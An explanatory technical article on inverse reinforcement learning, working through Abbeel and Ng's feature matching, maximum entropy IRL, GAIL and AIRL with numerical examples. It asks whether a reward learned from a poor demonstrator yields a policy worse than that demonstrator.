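# Can a reward learned from a poor demonstrator lead reinforcement learning to a policy worse than the demonstrator?

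## What does it mean to learn a reward from a demonstrator, and what counts as doing worse?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function, a rule for scoring what happens, from observed behaviour. A program records somebody performing a task, works out a scoring rule that would make the behaviour sensible, and usually then trains a policy, a way of acting, to score well by that rule. Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave early algorithms for it. Roboticists use IRL for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score.

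Most papers call the person or program being observed "the expert", but "demonstrator" is the better word because it implies nothing about skill. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the experts in many practical settings as "fallible demonstrators". The question is whether a policy learned from a poor demonstrator can perform worse than the demonstrator did.

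### Driving as a decision problem

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program must infer what a demonstrator is trying to do from behavior alone. It is in the position of a passenger who silently watches a novice driver, a few weeks into lessons, and has to work out the driver's goals from the driving.

The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's lane and speed, the distance to the car in front, and the colour of the traffic light. When the novice takes an action, such as braking or steering left, the state changes, partly by chance because other drivers may or may not make room. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. At an amber light, for example, the novice's policy might be to brake hard with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.1.

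A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. The return of a drive is the sum of these numbers, with later ones counting for less. The reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and each second of calm driving earns 1, three calm seconds have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because chance affects every drive, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over many drives. The optimal policy has the highest expected return, and reinforcement learning searches for it by trial and error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the combination of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor a Markov decision process.

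The reward in chess is easy to write down, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but the reward for driving is not. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a motorway driver trades off, including a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and not changing lanes too often. They say that although they can drive competently, they could not confidently specify the weights. Engineers who face this problem tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Someone teaching a young adult to drive uses the simpler method of demonstrating.

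### Copying actions or inferring a reward

The most direct use of a demonstration is behavioural cloning, in which a program uses supervised learning on recorded pairs of state and action to predict the action from the state, without using a reward. A small error takes the program into a state the demonstrator never showed, where its next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare cloning with inferring a reward, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy contains instructions such as "turn right at this junction", which don't help at a junction the demonstrator never reached. An inferred reward may instead contain a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can apply on any street.

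Abbeel and Ng measured the difference in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, where only a few regions carried any reward and 30% of moves sent the agent in a random direction. A copying program that repeated the demonstrator's action in states it had seen demonstrated, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than IRL to approach the demonstrator's score. Two cruder copying programs, which applied a single rule to all the cells in a region, never reached that score. Because the demonstrator was optimal, the experiment compares how much data each method needs but doesn't test what happens with a poor demonstrator.

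Classic IRL has two nested loops and starts with an arbitrary policy. The outer loop picks a reward under which the demonstrator scores higher than every policy found so far. The inner loop runs reinforcement learning on that reward to produce a new policy, and the outer loop then revises the reward to take the new policy into account. (Usage varies, and Gammelli and colleagues at one point put the reward step in the "inner loop".) In the car, the passenger's first guess might be that the novice cares about staying on the road. A policy trained on that guess stays on the road but drives at twice the speed limit. The novice doesn't drive that fast, so the next guess includes a dislike of speed.

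Abbeel and Ng compare the learned policies with the demonstrator using a fixed list of measurable features, such as whether the car has just hit another or which lane it occupies. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the loops stop when no choice of weights separates the demonstrator from the learned policies by more than a small tolerance. Newer systems often replace the hand-made list with a neural network that represents the reward, but they still alternate between learning a reward and training a policy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes one such method, which learns a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) and repeats the two steps until the cost settles and the policy reliably imitates the demonstrator.

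The stopping rule therefore measures resemblance to the demonstrator. It does not use the true reward, which measures how well a drive went, because the program never has access to it.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell identified a problem they called degeneracy, in which many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. Every later method has had to handle it. The extreme case is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so any way of driving is optimal, including the novice's. A reward that is the same for every state and action has the same problem, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives it as an example of a reward that does not distinguish the demonstrators from worse performers.

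Some of the ambiguity does not affect how policies rank. Doubling every reward doubles every return. Adding a constant c to each step of a task that never ends adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. If a crash can end the drive early, however, the constant does matter, because longer drives collect more of it. The ranking also stays the same if, for any function Φ of the state, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over a drive, the discounted added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the driver cannot change.

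Other rewards all make the demonstrated behaviour optimal but differ on nearly everything else. Suppose the novice stays in the middle lane of an empty, straight, three-lane motorway. A reward for being in the middle lane, a reward for distance from both verges, or a penalty for changing lanes would explain this. Nobody could tell them apart on that road, but they would lead to different driving if there were a slow lorry in the middle lane or one of the other lanes were closed.

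For a finite set of states, Ng and Russell found the exact boundary of the set. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, Pₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and P₁ for the table under the action the demonstrator takes. (They relabel actions so that this is action 1 in every state.) The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

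The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state from following the demonstrator's policy forever. The inequality therefore requires that departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it never increases the expected return. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. The sum of any two solutions is also a solution, so the set of solutions is unbounded.

To choose a single reward from this set, Ng and Russell favour one that makes the demonstrator's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, while keeping the rewards small and mostly zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer of their paper, presents these rules as intuitive heuristics among several that would work. That seems right, since the demonstrations rule out some rewards and the designer chooses among the rest by preference. More data would not settle the choice, because even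 perfect information about optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

The inequality describes rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. If the novice drives badly by the true reward, then the true reward violates the inequality somewhere, and a method that requires the inequality to hold will rule out the true reward. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward.

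### Worse than what?

The usual word for a poor demonstrator, "suboptimal", blurs the gap between a policy and the best possible policy with the gap between a policy and its demonstrator. Suppose the best possible driving policy collects a true return of 100 on some route and a novice driver averages 60. A program that learns from the novice and collects 65 is suboptimal, 35 short of the best, but it drives better than the novice. A program that collects 55 drives worse than the novice. If the demonstrator is instead a skilled driver who averages 98, a program that collects 90 does worse than its demonstrator, although it would beat the novice by 30.

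If V is expected true return, the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by V(best) − V(demonstrator), and the learner falls short of the demonstrator by V(demonstrator) − V(learner). Learning made things worse exactly when the learner's shortfall is positive. Warnings about poor demonstrators are often about the demonstrator's shortfall instead. For example, *Going Beyond Expert Performance* says the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling", meaning that a faithful imitator stays well below the best policy. This does not imply that the imitator does worse than the demonstrator.

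Whether a policy does worse also depends on whose reward is used to judge it. Abbeel and Ng define performance by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, which may differ from the one a bystander would use. In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated several styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The expected total for the collision feature was 0.1167 for the demonstrator and 0.1332 for the learned policy, about 14% more. On this feature, the learned policy therefore did slightly better by the demonstrator's aim and slightly worse by any ordinary standard of driving. Abbeel and Ng specified no true reward in that experiment and so reported no score. The two standards coincide for a demonstrator who means well but drives badly, which is the usual case in what follows. When the demonstrator's aims are themselves bad, the policy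 has to be judged by how good the outcome is.

A learned policy does worse than the demonstrator if its average true return is lower than the demonstrator's. Suppose five drives by the novice score 40, 55, 60, 65 and 80, for an average of 60. The 80 was probably partly luck with the traffic lights. A perfect copy of the novice would also average 60 over many drives, but it would appear 20 points worse if compared with the novice's best drive. Comparing with the optimal policy is also too strict, because almost any program that learned from the novice would count as a failure. A handful of demonstrations gives a poor estimate of the average, however, so a small deficit against five drives may be noise.

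### Three policies that go by the name of "the result"

People who say that IRL gave a good or bad result may have any of three policies in mind.

One policy we could compare with the demonstrator is the one the procedure itself returns, which the program has already compared with the demonstrator in its loops. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ends with a list of policies, one from each round, so there is still a choice to make. The designer can inspect them and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 rounds in the simulator. Or the program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations close to the demonstrator's.

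Another is a policy trained on the frozen reward. Someone takes the procedure's final reward, discards the old policies and trains a new one from scratch with reinforcement learning, perhaps for longer or with a stronger algorithm. The environment is the same, but this training lacks the outer loop, which included the step that would have detected the new policy drifting away from the demonstrator.

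The remaining policy is one trained on the learned reward in a changed environment, with other roads, another vehicle or different traffic. The prospect of reusing a reward in new environments is much of the reason to learn one. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and Rawat and Rust describe a very large application in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The ambiguity also does the most damage in a changed environment, because rewards that were indistinguishable on the old roads may favour different behaviour on the new ones. The fair comparison is with what the demonstrator would earn in the new environment, but often nobody has watched the demonstrator there.

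Whether the learner can do worse depends on which of these policies is evaluated. For the returned policy, Abbeel and Ng prove that under stated conditions its true return comes close to the demonstrator's, however good or bad the demonstrator is. They don't guarantee that the learned reward weights are correct, and write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". A policy trained on the frozen reward depends entirely on those weights, and in a changed environment it has to use them in situations that the demonstrations never covered.

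## Why does imitation through a learned reward reproduce the demonstrator's quality?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features. Under that assumption, a learner that collects the same feature totals as the demonstrator also collects the same true return, whether that return is low or high.

### The return depends only on feature totals

A feature gives each state a number between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward of a state s as

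R\*(s) = w\* · φ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in that state and w\* is the list of true weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Weights may be positive or negative, and their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Discounting and averaging both preserve sums, so the weights factor out of a whole drive:

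V(π) = w\* · μ(π),

where V(π) is the expected true return of policy π and μ(π) is its list of feature expectations.

Suppose only two features of driving matter, moving at a sensible speed and being too close to the car in front, and their true weights are 0.6 and −0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, a feature present every second totals 10. The novice's totals are 7 and 3, so the return is 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.0. A flawless driver has totals of 10 and 0 and a return of 6.0. A learner with totals of 7.1 and 2.9 has a return of 3.1.

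Abbeel and Ng bound the difference between learner and demonstrator, whose feature expectations they call μE, as follows:

|V(π) − V(πE)| = |w\* · (μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μE‖.

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the dot product of two lists never exceeds the product of their lengths), and the last step holds because the length of w\* is at most 1. In the example, the two lists of totals are about 0.14 apart and the returns differ by 0.1. The learner doesn't need to know the weights, because the returns differ by at most about 0.14 for every permitted choice of them.

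The inequality does not depend on the novice earning half of what a flawless driver earns. Gammelli and colleagues repeat the derivation in their textbook and write the demonstrator's policy as π\*, the usual symbol for an optimal policy, but no step assumes that the policy is optimal.

### How the loop closes the gap

It remains to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's. Each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and so is the demonstrator. The outer loop looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t:

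t = max over w of the minimum over j of w · (μE − μⱼ),

where j runs through the earlier policies and w has length at most 1. Geometrically, this is the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between the demonstrator's point and all the others, which is the problem that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, solves. The loops stop once t is no larger than the tolerance ε. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which sets the weights to the difference between the demonstrator's point and the nearest mixture it has built so far.

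In the two-feature example, suppose the arbitrary first policy drives slowly right behind a lorry, with totals of 0 for sensible speed and 10 for tailgating. The novice's totals are 7 higher for speed and 7 lower for tailgating, so the outer loop rewards sensible speed and penalises tailgating by equal amounts. The inner loop then finds the flawless driver, with totals of 10 for speed and 0 for tailgating. No choice of weights now gives the novice a higher reward than both policies, so the procedure stops.

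Neither policy drives like the novice, but a program that picks the flawless driver for 70% of drives and the tailgater for 30% matches the novice's average totals of 7 and 3. It also matches the novice's average return, 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × (−4.0) = 3.0. The last reward in the loop weighted the two features equally, whereas the true reward weights speed one and a half times as heavily as tailgating. The returns match anyway because the guarantee depends on the feature totals.

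Abbeel and Ng also prove that, for any true weights, at least one of the separate policies on the list does as well as the demonstrator, to within ε, and may do much better. Which one depends on the unknown weights, so a person has to test the policies and choose. With k features, k + 1 policies are enough to inspect, because any mixture of points in k dimensions can be rebuilt from at most k + 1 of them. In the example, the person would pick the flawless driver and double the novice's return. This explains why Abbeel and Ng promise performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's in their conclusion. The improvement comes from the person's judgement, which adds information that the demonstrations lacked.

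### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

The procedure always stops. Abbeel and Ng bound the number of rounds by a constant times

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the error as a fraction of the largest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards never exceed 1. When this fraction is 0.1 and there are 10 features, the formula in the proof gives about 7,000 rounds, while the driving experiment ran for 30.

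The demonstrations enter through the estimate of μE. Somebody has to average the feature totals over recorded runs, or trajectories, and a small sample gives a poor average. Abbeel and Ng allow half the error for this sampling and half for the loop. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, then gives a sufficient number of trajectories:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

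where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 10 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 2,000 × ln 400, or about 12,000 trajectories. Halving the error quadruples the number.

These are worst-case figures. For the driving test, which had 15 features, the formula requires about 19,000 trajectories. Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute trajectory, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that experiment's result. One trajectory was enough to show a driving style, perhaps because the motorway drive contained many similar encounters with other cars.

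In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Umar Syed and Robert Schapire gave a bound without the factor k. With 10 features, it requires about 10,800 trajectories if all other sources of error are zero. Its advantage shows when there are many features. With 1,000, it requires about 19,000 trajectories, while the older bound requires more than two million. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's projection method.

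### Almost as well, and almost as badly

Syed and Schapire also pointed out a drawback in the older guarantee. It limits the absolute difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's returns, so the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator "but also almost as badly".

The loop enforces the upper limit as well as the lower one, so a learner that starts out better than the novice comes down to the novice's level. Suppose the arbitrary first policy is a good driver, with totals of 9 and 1 and a return of 5.0. The novice differs from it by −2 and 2, so the outer loop picks a reward function that penalises sensible speed and rewards tailgating, and the inner loop produces the tailgater. The final mixture uses the good policy on seven drives out of nine and the tailgater on the other two, for an average return of 3.0, the same as the novice's.

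Abbeel and Ng's method reproduces the demonstrator's quality because it lets each weight be positive or negative, so the reward class contains the negative of every reward in it. A learner that does at least as well as the demonstrator under both a reward and its negative must do exactly as well under each. Syed and Schapire's algorithm requires someone to specify beforehand which features are good and which are bad, so the learner can do better than the demonstrator. They show that adding a negated copy of each feature makes their algorithm mimic the demonstrator again.

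The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes the same view of the 2004 method in his Arbital article *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He regards the method as direct imitation that uses reinforcement learning as a technical tool, and writes that it will never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk that a linear function of the features can measure. His claim is right for the mixture, up to the tolerance ε, but too strong if the designer picks the best policy from the list.

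### What happened on the simulated motorway

The nasty style was one of five that Abbeel and Ng demonstrated in their driving simulator. The car moved at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. Leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

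The table compares the demonstrator and the learned policy on collisions and right-lane use. The lane figures for each style add up to about 1, so they can be read as shares of driving time. The last column gives the collision weight in the reward that produced the policy Abbeel and Ng picked.

| Style | Collisions: demonstrator | Collisions: learned | Right lane: demonstrator | Right lane: learned | Weight on collisions |
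|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 | 0.1079 |
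| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0094 |

The learned policies copy whether the demonstrator hits or avoids other cars, but the match is rough in places. The nasty demonstrator spent 0.4667 of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent only 0.3196. The middle-lane driver was indifferent to other cars, yet the reward behind the learned policy is slightly positive for hitting them. Because the table reports a single selected policy, it does not test the mixture that the theorem covers.

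Syed and Schapire built a similar simulator with three features, for collisions, leaving the road and speed. They compared Abbeel and Ng's projection method with their own algorithm on two demonstrators. The "fast" one drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The "bad" one drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran their algorithm without a demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Who is driving | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
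|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the bad driver's figures to the last digit reported. Syed and Schapire give neither the number of runs nor error bars, so the exact agreement shouldn't be given much weight, but collisions and off-road events were two of the three features that the method matches, and the theorem predicts close agreement. Their bad driver was trying to drive badly, and a novice who means well but drives badly would be a different test, though the algebra is the same for both.

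### Larger reward classes

Hand-made features limit the argument to rewards that somebody thought to include. Later methods keep the matching and enlarge the class.

When the demonstrator makes mistakes, usually no single policy that is optimal for some weighted sum of the features has the demonstrator's totals. The 2004 method then needs a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures fit. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) produces a single random policy instead. Among all the distributions over routes that match the demonstrator's totals, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a route in this distribution is proportional to e raised to the power of the route's reward, so a route whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.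 To fit the weights, the program moves them in the direction of the demonstrator's totals minus the learner's, and stops when the totals match. The learner's expected return then equals the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Given the start and end of trips it had not seen, the program predicted a most likely route that matched the driver's actual route for 78.79% of its distance. A model that always picked the fastest route matched 72.38%. These scores show that the program learned to choose routes as taxi drivers do, but they don't measure whether taxi drivers choose well.

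Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, considered the largest possible class of rewards, which contains every function of state and action. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. A policy's return under any reward is the sum over all pairs of frequency times reward, so the occupancy measure works like a list of feature expectations with one feature per pair. They prove that if IRL can pick any reward in this class without penalty, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward, the policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so the trained policy is the demonstrator's policy, including its mistakes.

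The proof starts with the problem of finding the most random policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does. The learned reward consists of the multipliers that enforce this requirement. The problem has only one solution because of the randomness term, and reinforcement learning on the learned reward recovers that solution, provided it includes the same bonus for randomness that the IRL step assumed.

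Exact matching doesn't work in practice, because a few recorded runs visit almost none of the possible state-action pairs and the learner would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon's practical method, GAIL, trains a classifier to tell the learner's pairs from the demonstrator's and uses its output as the reward, so the policy gets more reward as its pairs become harder to tell from the demonstrator's. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0, and on a simulated humanoid it equalled the demonstrator.

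Two other methods in the same tests used the narrow linear reward classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. On the task with a walking "ant", both produced policies consistently worse than choosing actions at random, so a learner can fall far below a good demonstrator. Ho and Ermon's explanation is that if no reward in the class describes the demonstrator's behaviour well, a policy can match the demonstrator's expected reward under every reward in the class and still behave quite differently. All three methods trained networks of the same shape for the same number of steps, so weak reinforcement learning is a less likely explanation.

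Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) generalize this argument in *Of Moments and Matching*. The imitation gap, V(demonstrator) − V(learner), is at most the largest difference in value between the two under any reward in the class, provided that the class contains the true reward. Imitation becomes a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the reward that makes this difference largest. If the learner brings the difference per step down to ε, the gap over T steps is at most of order εT. Some problems reach that limit. For example, a learner that steers into a ditch on its first move with probability ε and stays there for the rest of the drive differs very little from a perfect driver per step but loses about εT in total. For cloning, which only compares actions in states the demonstrator visited, the limit is of order εT². With ε at 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the first limit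 is of order 10 and the cloning limit is of order 10,000, so the cloning limit exceeds the whole range of possible returns.

Recent papers refine this result. When the learner can represent only some policies, as with any neural network of fixed size, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term to the bound for the distance between the demonstrator and the nearest policy the learner can represent. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) extends the match from the average return to the full distribution of returns, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Such a learner would copy how often the novice has a terrible drive as well as the novice's average performance.

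### Hedging over all the rewards that fit

The matching methods never commit to one reward while they are still learning, and a small example shows why this matters. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-step version of the problem, motivated by the stage of training at which a language model learns from example answers. A program sees questions, each with an answer, and must then answer new ones. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and that the program considers two rewards, one under which only 0 is correct and one under which both answers are. A perfect demonstrator always answers 0, so both rewards fit the demonstrations, however many there are. A program that settles on the second reward and optimises it may answer 1 to every new question. If the first reward is the true one, the program then scores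 close to zero, even though it learned from a perfect demonstrator.

Joshi and colleagues' program assigns a weight to every reward in the class and gives the answer with the highest weighted total reward. In the example it answers 0, which is correct under both rewards. After each demonstration it lowers the weights of rewards under which the demonstrator's answer was poor and raises the weights of those under which its own answer was poor. The program gets no feedback on whether its own answers were right. Joshi and colleagues prove that the program's average true reward is at most ε below the demonstrator's, for any demonstrator, as long as the true reward is in the class.

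Matching a poor demonstrator's quality takes more demonstrations than matching an optimal one's. For a tolerance ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε if the demonstrator is optimal and as 1/ε² if it is arbitrary, so halving the tolerance doubles the requirement for an optimal demonstrator and quadruples it for an arbitrary one. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewards in the class. The result applies only to tasks with a single step, or with several steps whose outcomes are certain, so it doesn't cover motorway traffic.

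### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that the learner ends up about as good as the demonstrator depends on five assumptions.

- The true reward lies in the reward class. If the best weighted sum of features misses the true reward by up to 0.01 in every state, and γ is 0.99, Syed and Schapire's bound lets the learner fall a further 2 points behind, where the largest possible return is 100. Abbeel and Ng likewise find that the loss grows in proportion to the miss.

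- The inner loop finds the best policy for every reward it receives. Syed and Schapire show that a small, known shortfall in the inner loop adds about the same amount to the final error. A large or unknown shortfall leaves no useful bound. Christiano notes that the 2004 proof takes for granted a learner that can optimise any linear reward as well as the human can.

- The demonstrations suffice, in number and in length. The learner matches the recorded drives, so if the novice was unlucky on those days, the learner will be worse than the novice usually is. The drives must also be long enough to include the later rewards that still count. With γ at 0.99, leaving out no more than 1% of the largest possible return takes about 460 steps.

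- The environment stays the same. Feature expectations depend on the roads and the traffic as well as on the policy, and totals that match on one motorway may not match on another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under further conditions, a reward learned from an imperfect expert carries over to new environments "as well as the expert itself", apart from an estimation error. Those conditions restrict how the environments may differ.

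- The program acts on the mixture itself, or on the random policy that maximum entropy IRL produced by matching. At least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee by itself, as Syed and Schapire note, but the demonstrations do not reveal which. In the two-feature example the mixture returns 3.0, the same as the novice, and one of its two policies returns −4.0.

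## Can the learned reward, optimised on its own, lead to a worse policy?

It can, even in the same environment, because the guarantee Abbeel and Ng proved covers only the mixture of policies that the loops return.

### Why a weighted sum leads to a corner

The simplest case has a single step, so a policy's return is the average reward of the actions it picks. Suppose there are four actions, each described by two features, and the true reward is the second feature.

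| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The demonstrator picks A 40% of the time, B 30% and D 30%. This gives averages of 0.6 for the first feature and 0.3 for the second, so the true return is 0.3. Picking at random would earn 0.5, so this is a poor demonstrator.

On a graph with one feature on each axis, the four actions are the corners of a square and every policy is a point inside the square or on its border. The demonstrator is inside, at (0.6, 0.3), so a small enough move in any direction gives another policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights (w₁, w₂), moving by δ(w₁, w₂) for a small positive δ raises the reward by δ(w₁² + w₂²), which is positive unless both weights are zero. The demonstrator is therefore optimal only under the all-zero reward, and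 under that reward always picking A is optimal too.

The argument carries over to longer tasks with more features, because mixtures of policies fill the space between the individual policies. Poor demonstrators are often inside the achievable region, but one who skilfully pursues a bad aim, such as hitting as many cars as possible, can be on its border.

### The four actions, round by round

Starting from action A, Abbeel and Ng's projection method goes through these rounds, where the weights are the demonstrator's averages minus the nearest mixture's:

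| Round | Nearest mixture so far | Weights | Best action under them | True return of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) | D | 1 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.15, −0.15) | B | 0 |
| 3 | (0.613, 0.316) | (−0.013, −0.016) | A | 0 |

After the first round, the method mixes A and D, and the mixture closest to the demonstrator is 45% D. After the second round, it moves about 30% of the way from that mixture towards B.

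The mixture in the last row is about 0.02 from the demonstrator. With a tolerance of 0.05, the procedure stops there and returns this mixture, which picks A with probability 0.387, B with 0.297 and D with 0.316. Its true return is 0.316, close to the demonstrator's 0.3. A new learner trained on the final weights always picks A and earns 0, because both features now carry a penalty.

More rounds would not help. The next weights, about (0.004, −0.007), favour B, and the ones after that favour A again. The weights shrink towards zero, the only reward that fits, and their signs depend on which side of the demonstrator the last mixture landed. A learner that maximises the reward chooses the same policy however small the weights are.

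The first reward, however, leads to a true return of 1, more than three times the demonstrator's. So optimising a frozen reward can also beat a poor demonstrator, but the demonstrations don't show which round's reward to keep.

The choice of round does not matter when the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose the demonstrator always picks C or D and averages (0.6, 1). The method's mixture always keeps some share of A, its starting point, so the mixture's second average stays below 1 and the second weight is positive in every round. The best action is then always C or D, with a true return of 1.

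Maximum entropy IRL does find a non-zero reward for the poor demonstrator, because it assumes the demonstrator acts somewhat randomly. The weights that match the demonstrator's feature averages are about 0.41 and −0.85, and the second is negative because the demonstrator picks the second feature less often than chance would. The matching policy picks A 28% of the time, B 42%, C 12% and D 18%, and has a true return of 0.3. A new learner trained on this reward recovers the same policy if its training includes the same bonus for randomness. Without the bonus, it always picks B and has a true return of 0.

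### What is left in GAIL's classifier

GAIL has no fixed list of features, but its reward has a different weakness. For each state-action pair, the best possible classifier outputs the demonstrator's frequency divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and the learner's frequencies. If hard braking at an amber light makes up 1% of the novice's recorded moments and 3% of the learner's, the output is 0.25, and this low reward leads the learner to brake less. When imitation succeeds completely, the two frequencies are equal for every pair, so the output is always 0.5. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that this makes the classifier unsuitable as a reward.

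If D is the classifier's output, a common choice of reward is −log(1 − D). When D = 0.5 for every pair, each step earns about 0.69, so all drives of the same length score the same. If a crash can end a drive early, a new learner gains by making the drive last, however badly it drives. If the reward is log D instead, each step earns about −0.69, and the new learner gains by crashing at once.

Ho and Ermon describe the classifier as a "local cost function", meaning that a small step guided by it moves the current policy towards the demonstrator's behaviour. They did not intend it for training a new policy from scratch.

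A classifier close to chance doesn't prove that imitation succeeded. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game with a peg and a ball, GAIL's classifier was right only 55–60% of the time and its loss was about 0.68, where guessing gives 0.69, yet the policy played poorly. The classifier still held some information, since its output fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, and good players stay near the ball.

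Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), avoids the problem by building the policy's action probability π into the classifier:

D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π).

When D is 0.5 everywhere, eᶠ equals π, so the learned quantity f is the logarithm of the policy's action probability and still ranks the actions. If the demonstrator is optimal and random in the way the method assumes, f measures how much better each action is than the policy's average. If the demonstrator is poor, f still ranks actions by how often the demonstrator takes them. In the four-action problem, the demonstrator's most common action is A, so a learner that maximises f without a bonus for randomness always chooses A and earns 0.

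### Retraining from scratch

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained demonstrators on the true reward in simulated robot tasks, recorded 100 runs from each, and learned a reward with a method based on GAIL. They then froze the final reward and trained new policies on it from scratch in the same environment, with five random seeds. On the ant task, the new policies' true return was negative. On the hopper, walker and humanoid tasks, the new policies stopped improving well below the demonstrator's level.

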